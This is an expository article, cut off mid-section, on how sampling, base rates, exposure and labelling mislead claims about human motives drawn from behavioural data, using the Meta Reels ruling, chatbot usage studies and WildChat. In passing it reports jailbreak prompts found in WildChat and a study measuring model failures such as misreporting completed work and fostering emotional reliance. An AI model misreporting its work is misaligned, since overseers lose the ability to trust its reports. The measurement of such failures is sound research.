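# Inferring human motives from behavioural data: how sampling and base rates mislead learned models, and how to check

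## From recorded acts to claims about motives

People leave records of what they click, type and buy, and of how they answer questions in surveys and experiments. Companies, researchers and courts use these records, often with statistical models, to make claims about what people want or why they act as they do. These claims always go beyond the records, which contain acts but not the reasons for them. Research in survey methodology, psychology, economics and machine learning offers some guidance on when such claims are sound.

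A court ruling from November 2025 gives a clear example. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, had accused Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of holding an illegal monopoly. It argued in part that Meta neglected updates from friends and family, which users value most. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) disagreed. It conceded that users say in surveys that they want more posts from friends, but wrote that "what users really seem to want is Reels", the short videos that Meta picks for each viewer, mostly from strangers.

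The court based its conclusion about what users want on two Meta experiments that measured app use. In one, Meta gave Reels to most Instagram users and withheld them from a control group. The people with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. In the other, Facebook raised the amount of friend content in some feeds by 20% and cut it by 20% in others, and time spent on the app hardly changed in either case.

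The Reels test is very strong evidence of how long people watch, but much weaker evidence of what they want, because some viewers may have kept watching longer than they meant to, and their minutes count like anyone else's. The test on friends' posts was unlikely to find much. Meta's own staff had written that they were running out of such posts to show. Friends now supply less than 15% of the posts in Facebook's feed, Meta told the appeals court, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Even at 15%, a 20% boost would only raise the number of friends' posts from 15 in a hundred to 18. A user who wants to hear from her close friends gains nothing if the three extra posts come from acquaintances.

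The court was more skeptical of surveys. It noted that Meta's satisfaction scores followed the news, and rose when Mark Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth, although the apps had not changed. Its passage on Reels does not question minutes of use in the same way. It had less need to, because the legal question was whether users would switch to rival apps, and their reasons for switching mostly do not matter to that question. (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case in October 2026.) The problem arises when someone cites the Reels passage outside the case as a finding about what people want.

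### The basic terms

A **behavioural dataset** is a record of what people did. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026) analyses a simple example, a log of which app came to the foreground of a device and when. The log does not show whether the user posted, scrolled or checked a notification, or whether they opened the app on purpose or by mistake. A **learned model** is a statistical model with parameters fitted to data, such as a simple classifier or a large language model. For example, the program that ranks a Facebook feed uses a user's past reactions to posts to predict which new posts they will react to.

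A **motive** is the reason for which a person acts. Someone might open Instagram to find out whether her sister has had the baby, but the log entry would be the same if she had opened it out of boredom. A **preference** is a ranking of options. For example, she would rather watch Reels than look at a colleague's holiday photographs. Two people can share that preference but have different motives, if one wants to unwind and the other cannot stand the colleague. A **habit** is an act that a familiar situation triggers with little or no deliberation, such as reaching for the phone in every lift. A habit may continue after the person no longer has the motive that started it.

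A **base rate** is how common a behaviour or motive is in a stated population, before considering further evidence. According to Gulf News' *Monopoly case*, the court in the Meta case cited data that Americans spend 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on friends' content. These are base rates of a behaviour, measured in minutes. They don't give the base rate of the motive "keeping up with friends", because a friend's message may take ten seconds to read and still be the whole reason for the visit.

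**Selection bias** is a difference between the people or acts recorded and those a claim is about. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports on interviews that the company's chatbot, Claude, held with 80,508 account holders who accepted an invitation. These were active users who, as Anthropic points out, had already found enough value in AI to keep using it, so the interviews leave out people who tried it and gave up.

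An **artefact** is a pattern that comes from how somebody collected, labelled or modelled the data rather than from the people under study. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of web search, where people click more often on results near the top of the page, even when a lower one would answer them better. A model fitted to the clicks alone will overestimate the appeal of the top results because their position attracts some of the clicks.

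### The chain from act to claim

Survey researchers have long sorted their errors by source, and *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) extends the practice to the traces people leave on online platforms. It separates errors of measurement, where a trace is a poor stand-in for what the researcher wants to measure, from errors of representation, where the people on the platform differ from the population of interest. People on a platform are usually unaware that a researcher is watching, so they have less reason to make themselves look respectable than they would in a survey. However, the researcher did not ask the question, and someone else designed the page, filled it with content and decided which acts to save.

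In claims about motives, these two kinds of error are spread across a chain of seven links. The middle column below shows each link for the Reels test.

| Link | In the Reels test | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The population | Instagram users | The claim is about a wider or different group from the one under study. |
| The people recorded | Users with Reels and a control group without them | The people in the record differ from the rest in ways that bear on the motive. |
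| The options they had | Instagram with or without Reels, as Meta built it | People cannot choose what nobody offers them, so a missing option looks like a missing wish. |
| The acts logged | Time, openings, continued use | The log leaves out the details that would tell one reason from another. |
| The labels given | More time counts as more wanting | Whoever labels the act writes into it a motive that it does not establish. |
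| The model fitted | A comparison of two groups | The model picks up a regularity that predicts the label and has no connection with the motive. |
| The claim made | Users "really seem to want" Reels | The wording goes further than the evidence, from acts to reasons or from these people to everyone. |

The model here is so simple that little can go wrong with it, and the control group addresses much of the concern about who is in the record. The inference therefore depends mainly on whether the label is accurate. In other datasets the main problem may arise at a different step, and careful work at a later step cannot recover information lost at an earlier one.

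Anthropic's interviews illustrate the labelling problem. Claude sorted each person's hopes for AI into one main category, and "professional excellence" was the most common, at 18.8%. Many other interviewees had also begun by talking about productivity. They mentioned evenings with their families only when the interviewer asked what they hoped productivity would bring, and Claude then put them in categories such as "time freedom". If the interviewer had stopped one question earlier, Claude would probably have put many of them in the professional category.

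### The smart pantry and the inversion problem

Inferring a state of mind from an act is the hardest step, and Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan illustrate it with an imaginary "smart pantry" that observes what its owner eats and orders food to match. The milk never runs out, and occasionally the pantry orders a sample of something he had never heard of and turns out to like. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos and will eat any within reach. Until now he has compromised by buying a few small bags. The pantry records that he finishes them, so it orders large bags, then more large bags, and he ends up eating far more than he wants to.

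The pantry correctly predicts that its owner will eat the Doritos, so it passes the usual test of a learned model. But the maker promised a machine that learns what its owner wants, and this one learns what he will eat. The maker's greed isn't to blame, since Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the maker profits only if owners stay happy with the product.

Kleinberg and colleagues use the term **inversion problem** for cases where the goal involves a mental state that the data do not measure, so it has to be inferred from behaviour. Sonar poses the same kind of problem, because a submarine crew measures only the time an echo takes to return. The crew can calculate the distance by multiplying half that time by the speed of sound in water, which is known from physics for a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Without the speed, no number of echoes would give the distance. Inferring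 motives from behavioural data likewise requires a theory of how wanting, temptation, fatigue and habit turn into acts. Psychology has many such ideas, but Kleinberg and colleagues complain that few of them come with magnitudes.

This is why they say that "more data alone is not a solution." Imagine two pantry owners. One loves Doritos and regrets nothing; the other eats whatever is in front of him and wishes he had not. Both finish every bag on the day it arrives. After a year, the pantry has hundreds of entries on each man and its forecasts for both are nearly certain, but the two records are still identical. The men behave the same way when the bag is there, so no number of such entries can tell them apart. Theorists have proved this limit formally for some models of choice.

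The argument applies only to more of the same data. Kleinberg and colleagues say other kinds can help. The regretful owner might leave Doritos off a list he writes a week ahead, or admit the regret if somebody asked. For social media, they propose comparing quick acts such as clicks with slower ones such as reading an article to the end, and surveying a small group of users to learn how behaviour relates to satisfaction. They expect the result to be imperfect but useful. Even a pantry that only allowed for more than one explanation for why he eats the Doritos would serve its owner better.

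Their idea of what the owner "really" wants is debatable. They define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. This definition favours the deliberate self over the impulsive one. The pantry example holds even if one rejects the definition, because the small bags partly satisfied both selves, and the pantry upset that compromise without any sign that the owner had changed his mind.

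This gap can be measured on real platforms. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. The study relies on what users say, so anyone who trusts behaviour over self-reports, as the Meta court did, can discount the result.

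That reply is harder to make against an audit of Facebook that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. The news feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race or religion, even after the auditors allowed for users' interest in the content. The tool that suggests new friends showed no such pattern. Users choose friends more deliberately than they react to posts. The rule "go by what people do" therefore gives different results on the same platform, depending on which acts a model learns from.

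*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), an earlier paper by three of the four pantry authors, presents a formal model of users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want. In the model, some content changes that raise engagement make users happier, and others make them less happy. Some changes raise engagement steadily until people abruptly quit. The Reels figures do not look like that last case, since users with Reels were less likely to leave. But in the model a long session can also give users very little satisfaction, and its time log would be the same as a satisfying session's.

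### Common behaviour, one person's motive, human nature

"The data show that people want X" can mean that a behaviour is common, that a particular person has a certain motive, or that humans in general have it. Writers switch between these meanings, but evidence for one is not enough to establish another.

To show that **a behaviour is common**, one needs to count it among people who resemble a stated population, using one definition of the act for everybody and some idea of how often each person had the chance to do it. This requires no theory of the mind. The Meta court, for instance, relied on a panel of almost 50,000 users whose phone use Meta had tracked for several months. If those users resemble the rest, such a panel can establish how much time people spend on each app, but not why they spend it.

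Showing that **this person has this motive** requires evidence that distinguishes the motive from rival explanations in that person's case: acts from situations where those explanations predict different things, the person's own account, and the base rate of the motive among similar people. A mistake here also affects an identifiable person. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) attempt this with a system that takes screenshots of a person's computer use over at least four days and uses a language model to connect the observations into statements about motives. Nine participants gave 174 ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3, of these statements and plainer ones from an existing method. They rated the motive statements much more revealing (1.17 against −0.37) and slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

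That result is respectable, but the measure of accuracy is weak. Zhao and colleagues argue for inferring motives partly because people struggle to put their own into words, yet they judge accuracy by asking those same people. People may well find it easier to recognise a true description than to produce one, but they can also accept a false one that sounds plausible. The short observation period was also a problem. In a companion study, the system had data on one participant only from her spring break, and she found several of its statements skewed towards who she was that week.

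Showing that **humans in general have this motive** requires that kind of person-by-person evidence for many people of different countries, ages and platforms, and a pattern that persists when the interface changes. An average is not enough, because different patterns of individual behaviour can produce the same average. The head of Instagram said Reels increased time spent by 48%. If all users start from the same amount of time, that figure could result from every user adding 48%, or from one in ten adding 480% and the rest adding nothing. A large sample can also be unrepresentative. Anthropic's interviewees came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages, but all of them had an account with the same company and agreed to talk to its chatbot.

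## Checking who was recorded and how much each person counts

The first two links in the chain are the population a claim is about and the people in the record. A dispute about chatbots shows why both matter. Published estimates of how often people turn to chatbots for company or emotional support range from "more than for anything else" to about one message in fifty, mostly because the sources recorded different people and counted different things.

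### How common is companionship?

In April 2025 *Harvard Business Review* published Marc Zao-Sanders's ranking of the uses of generative AI, with "therapy/companionship" in first place. The news outlet Puck reports that the 2026 edition drew over 12,000 use cases from a year of social media posts and had the same winner. However, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used OpenAI's logs, found that only 1.9% of messages were about "relationships and personal reflection" and 0.4% were games and role play. The paper attributes the difference to the 2025 ranking's method, which relied on material collected and labelled by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles.

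That criticism is fair. People post about what they find worth telling, so someone who confided in a chatbot after a divorce is more likely to post than someone who had it shorten an email. The ranking is decent evidence that people use chatbots for therapy and companionship and like to discuss it, but it can't show how common those uses are, because uses too dull to mention never enter the collection. The 2026 edition adds little, since posts from the same kind of source would have the same bias.

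*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study of how websites restrict AI companies from copying their text, also examined what people ask of chatbots. It classed 12% of the recorded interactions in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as sexual role play. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of conversations with Claude as emotional, and under 0.5% as companionship or role play. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children and technology, asked teenagers directly for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). In that survey, 72% said they had used an AI companion at least once, and about a third said they had used one for social interaction or relationships.

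Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the newest conversations for *Bowling with ChatGPT* by paying 300 people to request their complete ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. Over time, more participants treated ChatGPT as a companion, and those conversations grew longer.

| Source | People recorded | Unit counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harvard Business Review* | People who wrote about AI on public sites | Use cases found in posts | Published in 2025 and 2026 |
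| Chatterji and colleagues | Logged-in adults on ChatGPT's consumer plans | Messages, one from each sampled conversation | May 2024 to June 2025 |
| Longpre and colleagues | Visitors to a free chatbot who agreed to publication | Recorded interactions | From April 2023 |
| Anthropic | Adult users of Claude | Conversations | 2025 |
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 | People | Spring 2025 |
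| Karnam and colleagues | 300 paid volunteers with long ChatGPT histories | Conversations and messages | December 2022 to January 2026 |

Chatterji and colleagues have the best evidence on ChatGPT itself, because they drew at random from about 1.1 million conversations instead of relying on volunteers. But they excluded users who gave their age as under 18 or had opted out of sharing messages for training, people who were not logged in, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Each exclusion could plausibly remove companionship at a higher rate than other uses. The teenagers Common Sense Media studied are missing altogether, and people may be quicker to delete an intimate conversation than one about a recipe.

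These exclusions probably do not explain the whole gap. Suppose they removed a fifth of all messages, and the removed messages were three times as likely as the rest to be about relationships. The true share would then be 2.7%, still far from first place.

A bigger omission is the many people who use a different product for companionship. Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, has more than 20 million users a month (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026, *AI Fiction in the Wild*), and OpenAI's logs cannot contain their conversations there. Programming use also differs between products, making up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages but 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this gap partly to different users and partly to the Claude figure covering only work.

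When the data was collected also matters, because ChatGPT's users have changed. In its first months, about 80% of active users whose first names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025, that share had fallen to 48%. A 2023 finding about what people want from chatbots therefore largely describes men who adopted them early.

The categories do not match either, so the 0.4% and the 12% do not measure the same thing. OpenAI's list of 24 has no entry for sexual content, so a request for an erotic story could fall under "write fiction" rather than "games and role play". Gupta and colleagues think the companies have little financial reason to be open about erotic use.

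### Shares of people and shares of messages

Two studies of the same users, dates and categories could report very different numbers if one counts messages and the other counts people. Imagine 1,000 people who each send 100 messages. If 100 of them each send 19 messages about companionship and nobody else sends any, companionship accounts for 1,900 of the 100,000 messages, or 1.9%, but 10% of the people sent messages about it.

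Given only the share of messages about a subject, the share of people who raised it could be almost anything. The same 1,900 messages could come from 19 people (1.9% of the group) who talk about nothing else, or from all 1,000 people, if most of them raised the subject twice in their hundred messages. If some people write far more than others, one very busy user could have sent all 1,900 messages.

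Karnam and colleagues' data show the same kind of gap. In a survey, 45% of their participants said they used ChatGPT for medical advice, while health accounted for 10.1% of the topics in their conversations. Both figures can be right, because someone who asks about a rash twice a year uses ChatGPT for medical advice but adds very little to health's share of the topics.

The teenagers' 72% has the opposite weakness. It includes anyone who has ever used a companion, so someone who tried one once counts as much as someone who talks to one every night. A better figure would be the share who use one at least weekly, or a full breakdown of how often each person uses one.

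Sampling a few messages from each person only partly solves the problem. Chatterji and colleagues drew a second sample with up to six messages from each of about 130,000 users, which stops heavy users from dominating. But if they took six messages from each of the hundred companionship users in the example, they would find no companionship messages for 27 of them. If only two in a hundred of a person's messages are about companionship, the chance of missing them all is almost 90%.

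The main 1.9% estimate may understate the share of messages that come from conversations about relationships. Chatterji and colleagues picked conversations at random, took one message from each, and weighted the results to match the total number of messages each day. By that description, a conversation of 200 messages supplies one message to the sample, the same as a conversation of two. If conversations about relationships are typically three times as long as others, they would make up about 5.5% of all messages. Nothing shows that they are that much longer, but companion conversations in the donated histories grew longer, so the possibility is worth checking.

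The choice of unit also affects what a trend means. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025, mostly within groups of users who had signed up at the same time. This rise does not necessarily mean that individual users were bringing more of their private lives to the chatbot. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months of 2024 and found that individuals barely changed what they used it for. Copilot's overall mix of uses did change, mainly because newcomers arrived with different habits.

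The two findings come from different products, but both could be true of a single product. For example, two people sign up for a chatbot on the same day. One uses it only for work, the other only for personal matters, and each sends ten messages a day. If the second person starts sending thirty, the personal share of their combined messages rises from 50% to 75%, although neither has changed what they use it for.

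Whether to count messages or people depends on the claim. Claims about what people want should be based on a count of people, but a company that wants to know how many emotional messages its chatbot must handle should count messages. At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume of about 2.6 billion messages a day, 1.9% is about 50 million a day.

### Heavy users and automated traffic

Counting people matters most when a few of them produce most of the records, as in *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put two chatbots, which ran on OpenAI's models, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Anyone could use them free and without an account, after agreeing twice to have their conversations collected and shared. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected about a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. The United States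 supplied 22% of the traffic, Russia 16% and China 10%.

This is a useful public resource, but its users are unlikely to be typical. Hugging Face attracts people with technical interests. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the free, anonymous service may also have drawn people with less money, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to get explicit content from the model. Users might also have kept private worries out of their conversations because they were told the conversations would be published.

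The contents are unusual in ways consistent with this. *Clio* (2024), a study by Anthropic, found that a large share of WildChat conversations asked for prompts to feed into Midjourney, an image generator. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, it found more people testing the limits of the models. Both collections differed significantly from the traffic on Claude's own site.

Gupta and colleagues then measured how much a few heavy users affect the results. Of 573,453 English-language WildChat conversations, 34% asked for fiction, including role play, fan fiction and erotica. When they kept only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. In the full set, 2% of users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and these users account for over a quarter of all English conversations. The study estimates that there were about 10,000 users, so 2% is roughly 200 people, with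 an average of more than 750 conversations each.

Gupta and colleagues found more than 30 conversations in which one user kept returning to a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to stop her parents' forced marriage. Over days, the user changed the school, added a magic scarf and made the hero's father a murderer. Counting each conversation separately would overstate how many people want time-travel romance, because all of these conversations came from one person.

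The same pattern appears in requests for forbidden content. Zhao and colleagues searched WildChat for well-known prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The most frequent, called "Narotica", occurred 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

The sharing of false news on Twitter was even more concentrated. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues matched accounts to more than 600,000 registered US voters and looked at what they shared during the 2020 election (*Supersharers of Fake News on Twitter*, 2024). They found that 2,107 people, 0.3% of the panel, shared 80% of the links to false news. A model trained on those links would learn mostly about these people, whose reasons for sharing may differ from everyone else's.

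Heavy users still belong in the data. Anyone who wants to know where false news on a platform comes from should study the supersharers first, but should not take their acts as evidence about the other 99.7%.

Some of the traffic comes from programs rather than people typing. In WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of conversations began with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others. The most common of these templates, with 200,698 copies, instructs the model to be "Zexy", a playful character in a group chat for players of a video game. These conversations look like the output of a program that somebody connected to the free chatbot. A classifier could easily label them as role play or casual chat, but they are not evidence that 200,000 people wanted those things.

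Most of this automated traffic arrived after September 2024, so it cannot explain the 12% that Longpre and colleagues reported in July 2024. A better candidate explanation is that a few users produced much of the adult content. Gupta and colleagues classed 10% of English WildChat conversations as sexually explicit, which is close to the 12%. But when Hicke and Tomlinson weighted every user equally, adult content made up only 0.4% of conversations among WildChat users active on ten days or fewer, and 0.7% among the most active group. Among occasional Copilot users, it was 0.6%.

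Part of that drop may come from the labels, because Hicke and Tomlinson's classifier gave each conversation a single topic and may have filed some erotica under creative writing. Creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations among occasional WildChat users and 3.5% among occasional Copilot users. Under these labels, WildChat still has more creative writing than Copilot when every user counts equally, but it no longer has more adult content.

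WildChat identifies people only by scrambled internet addresses, so any count of them is approximate. A family or an office can share one address, and one person can use several. Gupta and colleagues merged addresses from the same region that sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users. A careful study would report its result twice, first counting each act equally and then counting each estimated person equally, along with the share of acts that came from the most active 1% of people. If the conclusion changes between the two counts, it depends on the heavy users.

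### Why a million records can be worth 400

Weighting everyone equally doesn't help if the wrong people are in the record. Many readers assume that a very large dataset must be close to the truth anyway. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018) how badly this can fail. When a record covers part of a population, the difference between the average in the record and the true average is exactly:

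error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the record. σ is the standard deviation of the trait, a measure of how much people differ in it. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between having the trait and being in the record.

The formula follows from the definition of an average. Each person has a number R, which is 1 if they are in the record and 0 if not, and a number G for the trait. The average of G among recorded people is the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the square root in the formula. The formula holds whatever the shape of the data and whatever people's reasons for taking part.

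Suppose 100 million people use chatbots, 10% of them want companionship, and a dataset records one million of them, so f is 1%. For a trait that people either have or lack, σ is the square root of the share with it times the share without it, which here is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. If ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.3, or about 0.015, so the dataset will show about 11.5% instead of 10%.

A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, so with σ at 0.3, about 400 people give a typical error of 0.015. The million records here have an error of that size, which makes them about as accurate as a random sample of 400. In general, the equivalent random sample has a size of f / ((1 − f) × ρ²), which depends on the number of records only through f. An analyst who treats the million records as a random sample will report a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, when the estimate is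 off by 1.5 percentage points.

A correlation of 0.005 would be almost impossible to notice in this example. It means that 1.15% of the people who want companionship are in the record, against 0.98% of everyone else. That is still fifty times the correlation of around 0.0001 that drawing people at random from 100 million would typically produce. Meng took his value from surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, where he could compare the answers with the result. The correlation between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in a survey was about −0.005. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, were as accurate as answers from a random sample of about 400.

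WildChat covers a much smaller fraction of chatbot users. ChatGPT had over 100 million weekly users in late 2023, so even if every WildChat address belonged to a different one of them, f would be about 0.2%. With the same correlation, its 200,000 addresses would be about as informative as 80 people drawn at random. Nobody knows the real correlation for companionship, or even its sign, because anonymity may attract people who want companionship while the publication of their chats may put them off.

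The formula explains why a survey of 1,060 teenagers, if drawn nearly at random, can be more trustworthy than a million logs on a question about people. Large datasets can still be useful. If the trait is unrelated to who is in the record, ρ is close to zero and more data helps in the usual way. A comparison can also be accurate despite a large bias in the levels, if the same bias affects both sides. For example, a dataset that exaggerates creative writing by the same proportion every month can still show whether it is rising.

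### What reweighting can repair

Analysts usually correct an unrepresentative record by reweighting it. They compare the record with the population on traits they know for both, such as age or sex, and give more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Of Karnam and colleagues' 300 participants, 61% were men and 36% were women. Matching a population that is half male and half female would mean counting each man as about 0.82 of a person and each woman as about 1.39.

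Weighting works well when the researchers caused the imbalance. To study heavy users, Hicke and Tomlinson sampled about 250 Copilot users for each number of active days, although far more people use Copilot once than use it 40 times. They know how they sampled, so weights could correct the imbalance. OpenAI's logs come from a table whose sampling rate varied over time, and Chatterji and colleagues used weights to correct for that.

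Weighting works much less well when people choose whether to take part. Weighting by sex assumes that women who took part resemble women who did not. If the motive under study makes people take part, that assumption is false in every group, and no weight based on age or sex can correct for the difference.

Take 10,000 chatbot users, half of them young and half older. Companionship is what 20% of the young and 10% of the older users want, so the true figure is 15%. A researcher asks for volunteers. Young people are twice as likely to volunteer as older people, and within each age group, people who want companionship are twice as likely to volunteer as the rest:

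| | Want companionship | Others | Share among volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young (5,000) | 80 of 1,000 volunteer | 160 of 4,000 volunteer | 33% |
| Older (5,000) | 20 of 500 volunteer | 90 of 4,500 volunteer | 18% |
| All, unweighted | 100 | 250 | 29% |
| All, weighted by age | | | 26% |

The weights fully correct the excess of young people, but the estimate falls only from 29% to 26%, and the true figure is 15%. Checking only the weighted sample's age mix would not reveal this error.

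To correct the rest, the researcher would need to know how many people in the population want companionship, which is what the study was trying to find out. A small random survey that asks about the motive can provide an estimate, and the researcher can then use the large dataset to study how those people behave. Karnam and colleagues' sample would need this sort of correction, because they accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and anyone who didn't want researchers to read their chats could decline. Their records have one advantage over WildChat's, which is that participants wrote most of them before they knew a researcher would read them. But their finding that ChatGPT increasingly serves as a companion is about committed users. In WildChat-4.8M, only 837 of 2.6 million addresses would have met their entry requirements.

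Without such a survey, an analyst can at least calculate how strong the selection would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the true share of role play were OpenAI's 0.4% and WildChat showed 12% only because of who used it. Role-play conversations would then have to be about 34 times as likely as others to be recorded. That would be absurd in most surveys, but it is plausible in a collection where a couple of hundred people produce over a quarter of the English conversations, because a few dozen enthusiasts who discover a free chatbot would account for much of that difference.

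### WildChat against real traffic

There is also good evidence in WildChat's favour. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested it against OpenAI's private records of actual use. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, removed the chatbot's last reply and had five recent OpenAI models write a new one. Another model then checked the new replies for 19 kinds of failure, such as inventing facts, encouraging emotional reliance or helping with violence. They compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's records, using roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

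The predictions were more accurate than one would expect from old conversations on a niche website. For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, they were within a factor of about three of the true rate on average. This is accurate enough to be useful because the most common failures occur about 10,000 times as often as the rarest. Across the full test, 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the true rate, and the errors were 1.86 times as large as when OpenAI predicted from its own recent traffic.

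The WildChat test also revealed quirks of individual models. GPT-5.1, for example, had learned to use a web search tool as a calculator, and it did so at similar rates in the test and in real use. Hiding the models' written reasoning from the judge, as an outside researcher would have to, only raised the average error from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. These results held even though the conversations were two to three years old.

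The method's errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of failure as for the other categories. These six, which include a model misreporting what work it has done, mostly arise during long tasks with tools, and WildChat has few such tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check the private half of their comparison. But they report a specific result, including the failures, and WildChat seems to be a reasonable substitute for private logs when testing how models behave in ordinary chat, even if its users are unusual.

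However, this tested models' failures, not users' motives. The same model answered in both settings, and the WildChat users only supplied the prompts. A model that misuses its search tool for arithmetic will do so whether the user is a novelist or an accountant. If novelists are six times too common in the data, the model's error rate may barely change, but the apparent demand for novels will rise sixfold. A threefold error also matters more when estimating motives. If companionship is measured at 1.9% of messages, the true share could be anywhere from 0.6% to 5.7%.

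Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison with Copilot is closer to a test of the users, and WildChat did worse on it. Among occasional users, creative writing was about six times as common in WildChat as in Copilot, programming almost three times as common, and travel only a fifth as common. But "small talk and chatbot", the category for jokes, casual conversation and questions about the AI itself, made up 2.4% of each. Together with the low figures from ChatGPT and Claude, this makes it fairly likely that openly social conversation is a small part of what people do with general-purpose chatbots. It is much weaker evidence of how many people want company from them, since someone who asks about holidays every evening for company will be counted under travel.

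## Checking what people were offered and what was logged

A click shows a preference only among the options the person saw. Someone who swipes past two football clips and then watches a cooking video probably prefers it to those clips. If the app never showed her a gardening video, the lack of gardening views in her record reflects the app's choice rather than hers. A person's **exposure** is what she saw or could have chosen. The platform largely controls it, often based on her earlier clicks.

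### Position, neighbours and defaults

Layout favours some options over others. Web search results, for example, get extra clicks from being near the top of the page, which is a form of **position bias**. The standard correction divides an item's clicks by the chance that people look at its position (described in Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh, 2025, *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*). Suppose every visitor looks at the top item on a page and 8% click it, while only 30% look at the tenth item and 6% of all visitors click it. Of the people who looked at the tenth item, 20% clicked it, so it is more than twice as appealing as the top one.

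The hard part is estimating the share of visitors who looked, such as the 30% here, especially when the page is more complicated than a simple list. Petrov and colleagues at the travel company Viator used a language model to estimate the chance that a visitor looked, based on logs. A ranking model trained with these estimates did about 2% better than the company's existing model on a measure that accounts for position, and equally well on the standard measure.

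A drop in clicks down a list can come from differences between the items as well as from position bias. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that on a platform for one-off jobs, the chance that a worker marks a listing as a favourite falls by about ten percentage points between the first position and the sixteenth. But the platform did not order the listings at random, so the ones at the top may be better.

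Shuffling the order separates the two explanations. *SILC* (2026), a study of video delivery, shuffled the videos within each batch that TikTok sent to participants. Participants' average engagement rating was 4.92 out of 7, the same as in normal sessions. TikTok shows one video at a time, so position probably matters less there than in a list. However, participants rated whole sessions, so an individual video might still get more viewing time early in a batch.

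How many clicks an item gets also depends on what is shown beside it. A mediocre documentary will get more clicks among nine bad films than among nine good ones. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) separates competition, where some items tend to appear beside popular or unpopular alternatives, from overexposure, where a system shows some items more often than others.

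*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) reduces such problems by comparing votes only between answers to the same question on a question-and-answer site, which removes differences in how many people visited each question. This comparison does not correct for the extra readers the most popular answer gets if the site puts it first.

Defaults create records without any choice by the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a Chinese short-video platform where videos start automatically and replay until the user swipes. A phone left on a table could therefore add to the recorded viewing time.

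The same problem affects settings. Suppose that out of 100 users, 20 want a feature on, 10 want it off and 70 do not care enough to change it. Then 90 users will have it on if it starts switched on, but only 20 will if it starts switched off. The users who changed the setting are much better evidence of what people want than the total number who have it on.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of exposure

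Recommenders cause a larger distortion, because they show items mainly to people who are likely to click on them. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 200 are fans of a certain kind of item. Fans click the item 40% of the time when they see it, and the other 800 users click it 5% of the time. The system shows it to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others:

| | Users | Chance of seeing it | Showings | Clicks | Clicks divided by chance |
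|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 200 | 0.9 | 180 | 72 | 80 |
| Others | 800 | 0.1 | 80 | 4 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | | 260 | 76 | 120 |

The log contains 76 clicks in 260 showings, a rate of 29%. If everyone saw the item, 80 fans and 40 others would click, a rate of only 12%. The last column recovers this figure from the log by dividing each click by the chance that its user would see the item. This is **inverse propensity weighting**, where "propensity" means that chance:

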